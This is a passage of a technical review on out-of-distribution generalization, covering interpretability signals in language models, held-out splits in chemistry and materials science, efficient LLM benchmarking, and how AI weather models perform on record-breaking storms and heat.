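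These methods depend on how much researchers know about the mechanism. For MMLU, they know something about how the model selects an option but little about how it works out the answer to an algebra or law question. On ordinary MMLU prompts, the model's confidence predicted errors slightly better than counterfactual simulation did (AUROC 0.810 versus 0.785).

### Must a predictive sign be a cause?

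The two studies are compatible. Li and colleagues show that a sign can be useful without causing the behaviour, but they present the suppressing heads only as proof that such cases exist. Huang and colleagues show that, on their tasks, causal signs were on average more reliable than non-causal ones when the prompts changed.

A barometer's reading falls before a storm without causing it, because both depend on the weather. The reading also falls when someone carries the barometer up a mountain. Similarly, an attention pattern may predict that a model follows a rule because one training process tends to produce both, but a different training process might produce the pattern without the rule. A sign that helps cause the behaviour is less prone to this problem, but it can also fail if the model reaches its answers in another way on new inputs.

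Internal activity that affects a model's answer also doesn't necessarily predict whether the answer is correct. Huang and colleagues found activity in some early layers that strongly affected the answer but was a poor guide to its correctness. They think the model computes these early results easily even when it goes on to make a mistake.

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) found a clearer example when they applied both methods to computer code. Two language models wrote programs and then judged whether each one was correct. To predict which verdicts were right, the researchers located the internal activity that controls the verdict, then trained their predictors on programs in one programming language and tested them on another.

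When the programming language changed, an ordinary probe's AUROC on Qwen3-Coder-30B fell from 0.761 to 0.668, while value probing's fell only from 0.758 to 0.728. On average, value probing scored 0.04 higher than the best non-causal method. Randomly chosen parts of the model's activity, equal in size to what the causal search selected, scored only 0.48 to 0.61 after the change, so the search had found something useful. On the other model, gpt-oss-20b, neither causal method was significantly better than the alternatives.

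In three of the layers examined in gpt-oss-20b, copying the selected activity produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time. But value probing on that activity scored only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than with randomly chosen activity. This is likely because the activity encodes the verdict itself, and a wrong "yes" can be as clear as a right one. In an earlier layer, where copying worked much less often, the selected activity was a better predictor.

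The predictors did even worse when the type of programming problem changed. When Campos and colleagues trained predictors for Qwen3-Coder-30B on contest-style problems and tested them on practical tasks, all the trained methods scored between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. Where the causal methods had an advantage, it came mostly from recognising problems on which the model's verdicts are unreliable. They were much worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones among solutions to the same problem.

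Causal findings do sometimes carry over to new inputs. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied a task like the names task and replaced the places and objects in the prompts with others. It reports that removing single features then reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 0.79 logits on average, compared with 0.89 on the original prompts. (Logits are the scores that softmax converts to probabilities.) But the change to the prompts was mild, and the model could still do the task. The bracket strings are a much harder test of whether an ablation result still holds, because they were chosen to make two rules disagree.

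The evidence someone needs therefore depends on what they want to do. A correlation that holds in the relevant conditions can be enough for a warning. Repairing the model by changing a component requires causal evidence, because removing an attention head that is only correlated with a behaviour may have no effect, or the opposite of the intended one.

### The geometry of familiar images

An internal sign of how a network will behave can also summarise its activity as a whole. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for such measurements on familiar images that predict how well a network will handle new classes of image. They compare their approach to medicine, where doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease well before biologists had worked out the pathways involved.

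The researchers trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had similar accuracy on test images from these classes, between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network and trained only a new final layer to recognise other classes. The accuracy of this layer shows whether the network's learned features are useful beyond the original ten classes.

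Inside a network, each image corresponds to a point, and the images of one class form a cloud of points. To describe these clouds, the researchers project them onto randomly chosen directions. Let N be the smallest number of directions that still lets a flat boundary separate the classes at least half the time. Their theory gives

N = P × D / [Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)],

where P is the number of classes and R measures how widely each cloud is spread. D is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which a cloud varies in ways that matter for separating classes. Ψ, the utility, lies between 0 and 1 and is low if the network compresses the clouds more than it needs to.

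A smaller D makes the familiar classes easier to separate, but networks with a small D and a small Ψ did worse on new classes. The researchers suggest that these networks rely on too few features, some of which may be shortcuts, such as the grass behind a cow. In a conference poster on this work, Chou and colleagues report that across five network designs, effective dimension had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.95 with accuracy on new classes, compared with 0.12 to 0.76 for training accuracy.

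The measurements were also tested on networks trained by other people. The software library PyTorch offers two versions of many image networks, and the newer version is more accurate on ImageNet, the image collection used to train them. The measurements correctly predicted which version would do better on another image collection in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time.

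However, the measurements favoured the older version of every network but one. In the published results, always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%). The study is therefore better evidence that the measurements detected a common weakness in the newer versions than that they can distinguish individual networks. For two large vision transformers, the measurements were right in only 5 of 18 comparisons.

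The measurements have a range of validity too. When Chou and colleagues kept the same classes but added noise to the images or pixelated them, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor and the geometric pattern no longer held. Untrained networks also have a high effective dimension and generalize badly, so the comparison makes sense only between trained networks with similar accuracy on familiar images.

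### A failure monitor for a robot

Internal signs could also warn an operator while a system is running. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studies OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. In a simulator, OpenVLA completed 57 of 100 attempts at a set of tasks, but only 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

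The researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activity to recognise the last steps before a failure. In failed attempts with the rectangle, the probe had an AUROC of 0.972 for ranking those steps above earlier ones. A simpler warning, based on how much the robot's actions varied when the image changed slightly, scored 0.496. When the researchers removed the rectangle and shifted the camera image instead, without retraining the probe, its AUROC fell to 0.689.

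Even the score of 0.972 does not show that the probe can predict new failures, because the attempts used to train and test it had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Mahato and Ren therefore describe the result as separating the steps in retrospect. The probe might also respond to how far an attempt has progressed, since the steps before a failure tend to come late.

A good ranking also does not guarantee a usable alarm. With the alarm threshold set so that 5% of the scores in runs with normal images were above it, the best probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt in those runs. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the robot often fails with normal images too, but an operator would still be interrupted often.

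A monitor is itself a model fitted to data, so it has its own range of validity. This is a particular problem for warnings about unfamiliar conditions, because the change that makes the robot fail may also make the monitor unreliable. A developer would have to test the monitor on attempts and kinds of disturbance that were not in its training data.

### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a good account of a model's internal workings can be a test of the model, alongside its benchmark scores. They say the account's claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. This means researchers must be able to prove a claim wrong, find the same mechanism in repeated analyses, and use it to anticipate failures they have not yet seen.

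A model that translates English into Spanish illustrates the problem, because the Spanish word for "doctor" needs a masculine or feminine article. Suppose that all the doctors in the training data are men, and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine article might then represent "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from a profession, which may be an unwanted bias. Ablating the neuron on familiar sentences would not show which it represents, but ablating it on a sentence about a man with another job could.

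*Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models develop during training, proposes a similar test in which researchers change the inputs so that the proposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts fail, then check whether the model behaves as the interpretation predicts. The bracket strings were designed to separate two rules in this way.

Lee and colleagues rate four common families of interpretation methods against their three standards and find that none meets all three. They rate attention analysis as failing every standard, including prediction. The bracket study contradicts the rating on prediction, since attention patterns predicted the rules of models with unseen training settings. The same kind of evidence can be predictive for one model and shift but not for another, so rating a whole family of methods is a poor substitute for testing the particular sign that someone plans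 to use.

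## Testing a model on conditions held out of its training

When a model's internal workings reveal too little about its limits, a developer can measure some of those limits directly. Instead of setting aside cases at random, the developer removes a whole range of conditions from the training data and tests the model there. This held-out regime test needs only the model's answers, so it works for a fitted line as well as for a language model. It has five steps:

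1. Choose a variable that will differ between training and use, such as altitude, year or hospital.
2. Remove every case in one block of that variable from the training data, for example all flights above 2 km.
3. Train the model on the remaining cases and measure its error on the block.
4. Measure the error of a model trained and tested on a random split of the same proportions, for comparison.
5. Repeat with blocks farther from the training data until the error exceeds the tolerance.

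A high error on the held-out block can also mean that its cases are difficult even for a model trained on similar cases. To check this, the developer can train a second model on data that include part of the block and test it on the rest.

The developer must also avoid using the block to make any choice about the model. Someone who trains twenty versions and keeps the one that scores best on the block has partly fitted the model to it. *MOTIF* (2026) describes a way to avoid this for perovskites, a class of crystals used in solar cells. The final test uses chemical families that are absent from training, and the researchers choose between versions of their method by holding out other groups within the training data.

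### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true relation is y = x² and all the training data have x between 0 and 0.5. The best straight-line fit is y = 0.5x − 0.042. Its root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 0.019, and testing on a random split of the data would give about the same error, however many points the developer set aside. On the block from 0.5 to 1, the error is about 0.29, or 15 times as large. The line is too low by 0.10 at x = 0.6, by 0.28 at x = 0.8 and by 0.54 at x = 1. A user who accepts an error of 0.1 can therefore use the line up to about x = 0.6.

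A developer with no data above 0.5 can still run a smaller version of the test. A line fitted on 0 to 0.25 has an error of 0.005 there and 0.072 on 0.25 to 0.5, again 15 times as large. This is a good reason to distrust the final line above 0.5. But the ratio stays the same only because the curve is x². If the curve were straight below 0.5 and bent above it, the line would pass the smaller test and still fail in use.

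The test can also reverse the ranking of two models. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, can fit the curve between 0 and 0.5 far more closely than a line. Outside the training range, however, forests tend to predict a constant (Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues, 2025, *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*). At x = 1 the forest would predict about 0.25, an error of 0.75 compared with the line's 0.54.

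### Choosing what to hold out

Many developers test a model on data from a period or place held out of its training. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses several such tests. In one, the models are trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Others test models on wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, or on tissue samples from a new hospital.

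Chemists often hold out families of molecules. They tend to make new molecules as small variations on old ones, so a random split puts near-copies of the training molecules in the test set. A scaffold split groups molecules by their scaffold, meaning their rings and the chains that link them, and puts each group entirely in the training set or the test set. But replacing one atom in a ring can create a new scaffold, so very similar molecules can still end up in both sets. A cluster split groups molecules by overall similarity and holds out whole clusters.

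*A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites research on 60 sets of cancer-cell data in which scaffold splits made models look significantly better than cluster splits did. It also cites an older finding that very dissimilar test sets give overly pessimistic estimates of performance, while splits by date give the most realistic ones. Chemists keep making some molecules that resemble earlier ones, and a split by date includes these in realistic proportions. But most public chemical data sets do not record dates.

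### How much worse the scores are

The difference between random and held-out scores varies greatly. In *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026), switching from a random split to a scaffold split raised a model's error by 38% on ESOL, a set of measurements of how well molecules dissolve in water, and by 83% on FreeSolv, a set of only 642 molecules.

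The result of a held-out test depends on the score used as well as the split. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained to generate molecules had a loss only about 2% higher on held-out scaffolds than on a random test set. But the models almost never generated molecules with those scaffolds. For one model, a measure of the distance between generated and test molecules rose from 2.84 to 13.17.

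Researchers looking for new materials or drugs often want molecules with extreme properties, so for *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) held the molecules with the rarest values of each of ten properties out of training. Even the best model's average error was three times as high on these molecules as on those with more typical values. The weaker models could typically distinguish unusual molecules from typical ones, but their predictions levelled off near the edge of the training range.

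Pretraining on large collections of molecules reduced the error of three chemical language models by 12% to 35% on familiar molecules, but made a negligible difference on held-out ones. Tuning another model's training settings reduced its error in predicting the density of held-out molecules by 60%. But the researchers chose those settings by how well the model did on the same held-out molecules, so the improvement might be smaller on a new set.

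No model did well on four properties that depend on a molecule's electrons. Antoniuk and colleagues suspect this is because the models' inputs do not describe the electrons explicitly. If so, the models lack information they need, much as the pilot's rule for lift lacks air density, and training them on more molecules of the same kind would do little to help.

### When a new category is still interpolation

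A test can hold out a whole category and still be easy. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 held-out tests on three large databases of crystals. In most of the analysis, the models predicted formation energy, which compares a material's energy with that of its separate elements. Some tests held out every material containing a certain element, or any element from a certain row or column of the periodic table. Others held out every crystal with a certain symmetry.

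The researchers scored predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. On a random split of one database, a graph neural network scored 0.996. When they held out one element at a time, it still scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, and a much simpler model built from decision trees did so for 68%. Predicting crystals with a held-out symmetry was easier still, because a slight distortion can change a crystal's symmetry, so similar crystals remained in the training data.

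To explain these results, Li and colleagues used the models' internal representations to plot the materials in two dimensions, then measured how densely the training data surrounded each test material. When they removed materials containing magnesium from the training data, 76% of those materials still lay in regions that the remaining data covered well. When they removed materials containing oxygen, 87% lay outside the well-covered regions, and R² for these was close to 0. R² was above 0.9 for some of the oxygen materials that lay within the well-covered regions.

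Most of the models receive each element as a list of properties, such as its position in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons. Magnesium is therefore close to elements in their training data. A language model that receives elements only as text did worst on most of the single-element tests, although it scored well on a random split. Whether a new element requires extrapolation depends partly on how the developer represents it in the model's input.

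The maps can mislead. Balestriero and colleagues showed that reducing high-dimensional data to a few dimensions can make points appear to lie inside a region when they lie outside it. Here, errors tended to be higher where training data were sparse, but the density of the training data did not reliably predict the error for individual materials.

The effect of more training data also depends on whether the data covers the test materials. More data steadily improved the models on tests that were really interpolation. But increasing the number of training materials without hydrogen from 10,000 to 1 million raised the error on materials with hydrogen fivefold. Li and colleagues also found that 92% of the materials with five or more elements in an earlier study lay in well-covered regions. That study had trained models only on simpler materials and presented their success on these as an ability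 that emerged in large models.

### No single split is the hardest

One response is to hold out the cases that are farthest from the rest. In *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict how a drug behaves in the body by holding out groups of molecules with unusual physical and chemical properties and few similar neighbours. The error was higher than with a scaffold split of the same proportions on all six tasks, by a median of 87%. They also tried Lo-Hi and DataSAIL, two published methods that keep training and test molecules dissimilar. The table gives the AUROC scores.

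| Property | Scaffold split | Lo-Hi | DataSAIL | Remote, sparse molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing from the blood into the brain | 0.879 | 0.695 | 0.618 | 0.409 |
| Absorption in the intestine | 0.717 | 0.691 | 0.412 | 0.538 |
| Liver damage | 0.811 | 0.760 | 0.682 | 0.584 |

The score of 0.409 is below chance, so the model tended to rank the molecules in the wrong order. The share of test molecules that can enter the brain fell from 65% in the least remote fifth to 14% in the most remote, while the model's average prediction rose from 71% to 91%. A graph network scored 0.659 on the same test, so the reversal depended on the type of model, but the graph network also did much worse than on the scaffold split.

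*Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026) describes another model of the same property, whose score fell only from 0.972 on a random split to 0.959 on a scaffold split. This small drop is good evidence that the model works on new scaffolds of the usual kind, but the results of Zheng and colleagues suggest that it is weak evidence of how the model would perform on molecules very unlike those in the training set.

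Which molecules count as remote depends on how chemists describe them. Zheng and colleagues measured novelty in several standard ways, and the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.32. No split was the hardest on every task, so they recommend reporting results on their split alongside results on existing ones.

### Stronger language models as a held-out regime

The same kind of test can check a method for evaluating AI models. Running a language model on a full benchmark (a standard set of test questions) can be expensive, so researchers look for a small subset of questions that predicts the full score. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) fitted several such methods to the results of 30 language models, using a tenth of the questions. Their own method selects questions that are informative about the full score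 without duplicating one another, then fits a regression that predicts the full score from a model's answers.

They tested the methods on models similar to those 30, on a family of models held out of the fitting, and on stronger models. In the last test, they fitted the methods to models from the weaker half and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

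| Method | Similar models | New family | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected questions and regression | 1.9 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| Average score on random questions | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Random questions with a correction | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

The best method for similar models was also best for a new family, but its error was about six times as large for stronger models. It put 24% of pairs of strong models in the wrong order, compared with 8% in the ordinary test. Bowyer and colleagues explain that the method relies on patterns in the earlier models' answers. It also favours questions of medium difficulty. A model much stronger than the earlier ones may answer all of these correctly, so its answers no longer show how strong it is.

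An average over random questions uses no information about earlier models, so it doesn't rely on a learned relation that could fail. The corrected version uses earlier models' answers, but it refits their relation to each new model's answers and then adjusts for the remaining bias. The selected questions are still better for tracking a model during training, where its scores resemble those used for fitting, but random questions are better for evaluating a newly released model that is stronger than all earlier ones.

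### A bound with a term that nobody can observe

All these tests need correct answers for the held-out cases. In a new setting, developers often have plenty of inputs but no answers, as when a hospital has scans that no doctor has yet examined.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound on the error of a model that sorts cases into two classes. Let H be the set of rules that the training procedure can choose from, and h the rule it chose. Apart from a term for sampling error, the bound is

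error of h in the new setting ≤ error of h in the training setting + D + λ.

D measures how much the inputs differ between the two settings. Any two rules in H disagree on some share of the cases in each setting, and D is the largest difference between those two shares across all pairs of rules. λ is the lowest error, summed over both settings, that any single rule in H can achieve.

The proof compares h with h*, the rule that achieves this lowest total. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most D higher than in the training setting, where they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these limits gives the bound.

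Developers can estimate D from inputs alone, but λ depends on the correct answers in the new setting. Suppose the inputs have the same distribution in both settings, so D is 0, but every correct answer is reversed. A rule that is wrong on 5% of the training cases is then wrong on 95% of the new ones. Every rule's two errors add up to 100%, so λ is 100% and the bound allows any error rate in the new setting. If the correct answers had stayed the same, λ might be close to zero, but the inputs would look identical. A developer who relies on the bound therefore has to assume that some rule works well in both settings.

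### Accuracy on the line

Real models often follow a much narrower pattern than the bound allows. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, including neural networks and older methods, and compared each one's accuracy on familiar and shifted images. They rescaled both accuracies with the probit function, which converts 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 98% to about 2. On many of the shifts, the rescaled accuracies lay close to a straight line. The line had an R² of 0.984 for the satellite images from later years and 0.995 for CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set that imitates the CIFAR-10 photographs.

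If a model's rescaled accuracy on CIFAR-10 is z, its rescaled accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 is about 0.842z − 0.216, according to *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). A model with 90% accuracy on the original photographs in CIFAR-10 should therefore have about 81% on the new ones in CIFAR-10.1, and a model with 95% should have about 88%. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data changed both accuracies but not the relationship between them.

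Finding the line still requires labelled images from the new setting. Baek and colleagues avoid this by measuring how often two models give the same answer, which requires no labels. They found that when accuracies lie on a line, neural networks' agreement rates lie on nearly the same line. For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line is 0.857z − 0.205. It predicts 88.6% for the model with 95% accuracy, less than a percentage point from the accuracy line's prediction.

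On data sets where the pattern held, their estimates were wrong by an average of 2 percentage points or less. They offer no proof that agreement must follow accuracy, and the match holds only for neural networks. They note that no method can work on every shift without further assumptions, which is the same obstacle as λ.

### Where the line breaks down

The best-known exception is Camelyon17, a data set of tissue samples that tests models on samples from a new hospital. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on samples from the training hospitals had between 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% accuracy at the new one. As with the eye-pressure models of D'Amour and colleagues, accuracy under the training conditions barely helped to identify which models would work elsewhere.

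Models that are more accurate on familiar data can even be less accurate on new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of ten networks already trained on Camelyon17, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that did slightly better on familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. The researchers found similar patterns, to different extents, on four of five other data sets.

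Teney and colleagues explain that a feature can help in one setting and mislead in the other. If one hospital's slides have a distinctive stain and also contain more tumours, a model gains accuracy there by relying on the stain and loses it elsewhere. They also explain why earlier studies missed the pattern. The downward trends disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. Choosing a model only by its test score in the familiar setting can therefore reject the versions that work best in the new one.

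*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that the relation can also be negative when the training data contain both wrong labels and misleading features. In its experiments on coloured digits, the relation was negative when models fitted the wrong labels exactly, but stayed positive when training stopped earlier.

If several models learn to rely on the same misleading feature, they will make the same mistakes and therefore agree. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that agreement matches accuracy almost perfectly without such features but exceeds it when they are present, so an estimate of accuracy based on agreement would be too high.

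In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted data sets. They scored each method's ranking of the models by rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is exactly right and −1 when it is exactly reversed. The Agreement method scored 0.991 on photographs with artificial distortions such as noise and fog, but −0.637 on Camelyon17. No method was reliable on all the data sets. On three data sets built around misleading features, at most one of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7.

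Baek and colleagues recommend first checking whether the agreement rates lie close to a line. For Camelyon17 the R² of the agreement line was only 0.226, so a user who made this check would have known not to trust the estimate. The check gives less protection against a shortcut that all the models share.

### Conditions that nobody held out

A developer can hold out only conditions that the data contain. The pilot who flew only near sea level had no high-altitude flights to hold out. The developer also has to think of the right variable to test. For example, more tests of Ingenuity in thin air would not have revealed the weakness in its navigation, which depended on a different variable.

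Tests at growing distances from the training conditions work best when the error grows gradually. They can miss a threshold like the one in the P-38's dives. Passing the test on one held-out block after another is evidence that the model will work a little farther out only if the same causes still dominate there, and the test scores do not show whether they do.

Developers can test a model somewhat further outside its training conditions by holding out the most extreme events on record, as meteorologists do with storms, or by searching for inputs on which the model fails. These tests are still limited to events that people have recorded and inputs they can generate.

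## Weather and climate models on events outside their record

Meteorologists forecast the same weather with two kinds of model, one built from physical equations and one trained on past weather. When a trained model fails on an unprecedented storm, they can check whether the physics-based model predicted it correctly or whether the storm was hard to predict.

### Equations and trained networks

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells. Starting from an estimate of the current weather, it uses the equations for the motion, heat and moisture of air to calculate the state of each cell a short time later, and repeats this until it reaches the time being forecast. These equations don't change when a day is hotter or a storm stronger than any on record. But the model uses approximate formulas for thunderstorms and other processes smaller than a cell, and Messori, Lau and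 colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, note that formulas that work well in most conditions may work less well in extremes.

A trained model replaces the physics calculation with a neural network that predicts the state of the whole atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead from its current state. To forecast further ahead, the network uses its own output as the next input. Most such networks learn from about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). These networks run thousands of times faster than physics-based models and are usually more accurate on average. GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, was more accurate than ECMWF's high-resolution forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures.

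Trained models are not fully independent of physics-based models. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model, and that trained models generally get their starting conditions from such a model too.

Neural networks that forecast the weather have not simply learned the physical equations. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained one network to forecast the weather and another to work out earlier weather from later weather. The forecasts were useful for 9.1 days ahead and the reconstructions for 6.5 days back. Running the equations backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing then amplify every small error. The researchers attribute the networks' success to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest processes, where errors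 grow quickest. Because the networks follow a different rule from the equations, they may fail in a record-breaking storm even though the equations still hold.

### Removing the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI weather model can predict a "gray swan", an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They created artificial gray swans by retraining FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, without the strongest storms.

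Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa). The researchers removed every moment from the 1979–2015 training data at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This removed roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5, the top three levels of the hurricane scale, and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another with a random quarter of the data removed but the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times from different random starts.

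The test set contained 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that the researchers classed as Category 5 because their pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. The two comparison versions forecast the strengthening of these storms fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. The typical forecast from the version trained without any strong tropical storms barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast began after the storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

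The ordinary scores would not have revealed the problem, because the three versions were about equally accurate on global weather, on weaker storms and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms. The error was also especially dangerous, because the model predicted a moderate storm when a devastating one was coming, with no indication that the forecast was unreliable.

This version's training data still contained many storms with pressures below 988 hPa outside the tropics. But those storms draw energy from the contrast between warm and cold air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from the heat released when water vapour condenses. The relation between pressure and wind is therefore different, and the examples from outside the tropics did not help with tropical cyclones.

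The result changed when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean from the training data. A version trained without them in the western Pacific predicted that every Category 5 storm tested there would strengthen, and many of its forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms, it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. A version trained without strong storms in the North Atlantic also had some success there. They found this surprising because the inputs implicitly encode where on the globe a storm is, so the network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean.

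An event can be new to a model in location, when the training data include similar events of the same strength elsewhere, or in intensity, when the training data include nothing as strong anywhere. FourCastNet could partly handle events that were new in location but not those that were new in intensity.

The experiment also tested a common proposal for improving extrapolation, making networks obey known physical laws. In a real cyclone, the pressure difference that pulls air inwards nearly balances the centrifugal force and the effect of the Earth's rotation. The forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the network had been trained on strong storms, and to about the same degree. A network can therefore forecast strong storms reasonably well without obeying the balance, and enforcing it might not improve forecasts of storms stronger than those in the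 training data.

The study covers one model and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to newer models that learn in the same way, but retraining those models would take far more computation.

### New to Dubai but not to the world

On 16 April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. The airport recorded 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, average rainfall over a 100-kilometre square around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that square that could have been in the training data of GraphCast and another network, FuXi, was 33 mm.

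Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that GraphCast nevertheless predicted a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing and place right, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event fairly well.

The wind and the humidity over Dubai were each near the edge of the local record but within it. Their combination had never occurred there, and it carried far more moisture northwards than any earlier storm had. Checking one variable at a time would have missed this, as with the 50-year-old Hispanic patient in the medical example. However, the training data contained many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, from elsewhere between 20° and 50° latitude in the Northern Hemisphere.

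Sun and colleagues propose that GraphCast succeeded by "translocation", meaning that it learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, rather than by extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai. To look for translocation, they calculated which parts of the input affect GraphCast's six-hour rainfall forecast for Dubai. Most of the influence was local, but some came from as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. This shows that distant conditions can affect the forecast, but not that GraphCast learned from distant storms. Settling the question would require retraining GraphCast without those storms, which the researchers considered too expensive.

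A further comparison counts against extrapolation. GraphCast poorly forecast the peaks of the hemisphere's five heaviest rainstorms of the same type from 2020 to 2023, each with more than 90 mm in 12 hours. Storms like these are at the edge of the global record, so the model had few examples from other regions to learn from. The local record is therefore a poor guide to which events lie outside the data of a model trained on the whole globe.

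### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues collected every local heat, cold and wind record broken in 2020 to find out how common such failures are (*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, 2026). The records were the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017, for each calendar month in each grid cell of land outside Antarctica. The weather in 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. A single heatwave can account for many of these cases because it covers many cells and lasts for days.

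Zhang and colleagues compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, with three neural networks: GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three networks predicted wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the networks at almost every lead time. The networks predicted too few records, and they forecast hot records as too cool and cold records as too warm. These temperature errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

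The three networks also tended to make errors on the same events, so checking whether several of them agree would be a weak safeguard.

### What a single forecast represents

Two studies from October 2026 dispute the conclusion. They point out that GraphCast and similar networks learn by minimising squared error, and that the forecast with the smallest squared error is the average of all the outcomes still possible, which is milder than the most extreme of them.

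Suppose that, given everything known today, the temperature in two days' time follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and that the local record is 40°C. The best possible forecast of the average is 38°C. The record has a 16% chance of being broken, and when it is, the temperature averages about 41.1°C, so the forecast is 3.1°C too low on average. When the temperature passes 42°C, which is rarer, the forecast is 4.7°C too low on average. Even the best forecast of the average therefore has a larger error when the record is broken by a wider margin.

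HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, so it can produce a peak that an average would smooth out. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing HRES with a network's average mistakes a difference in the type of forecast for a difference in quality.

Selecting events by their outcome can favour models that predict too many extremes, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where both forecasts, rather than the observations, exceeded the record. HRES still did better. This addresses part of the objection, but comparing forecasts of the same type addresses it more fully.

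### Comparing ensembles with ensembles

Weather services usually run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or calculations. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed a record, the forecast chance of a new record is 20%. Newer AI models produce ensembles too. Wessel and colleagues compared two of these models, both from Google DeepMind, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. The two were WeatherNext 2 (also called FGN) and an operational version of GenCast.

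The error of each forecast probability is its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't. For forecasts made three days ahead, this error was 24% lower for FGN and 21% lower for GenCast than for the physics-based ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the observed records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN and 11–21% for GenCast.

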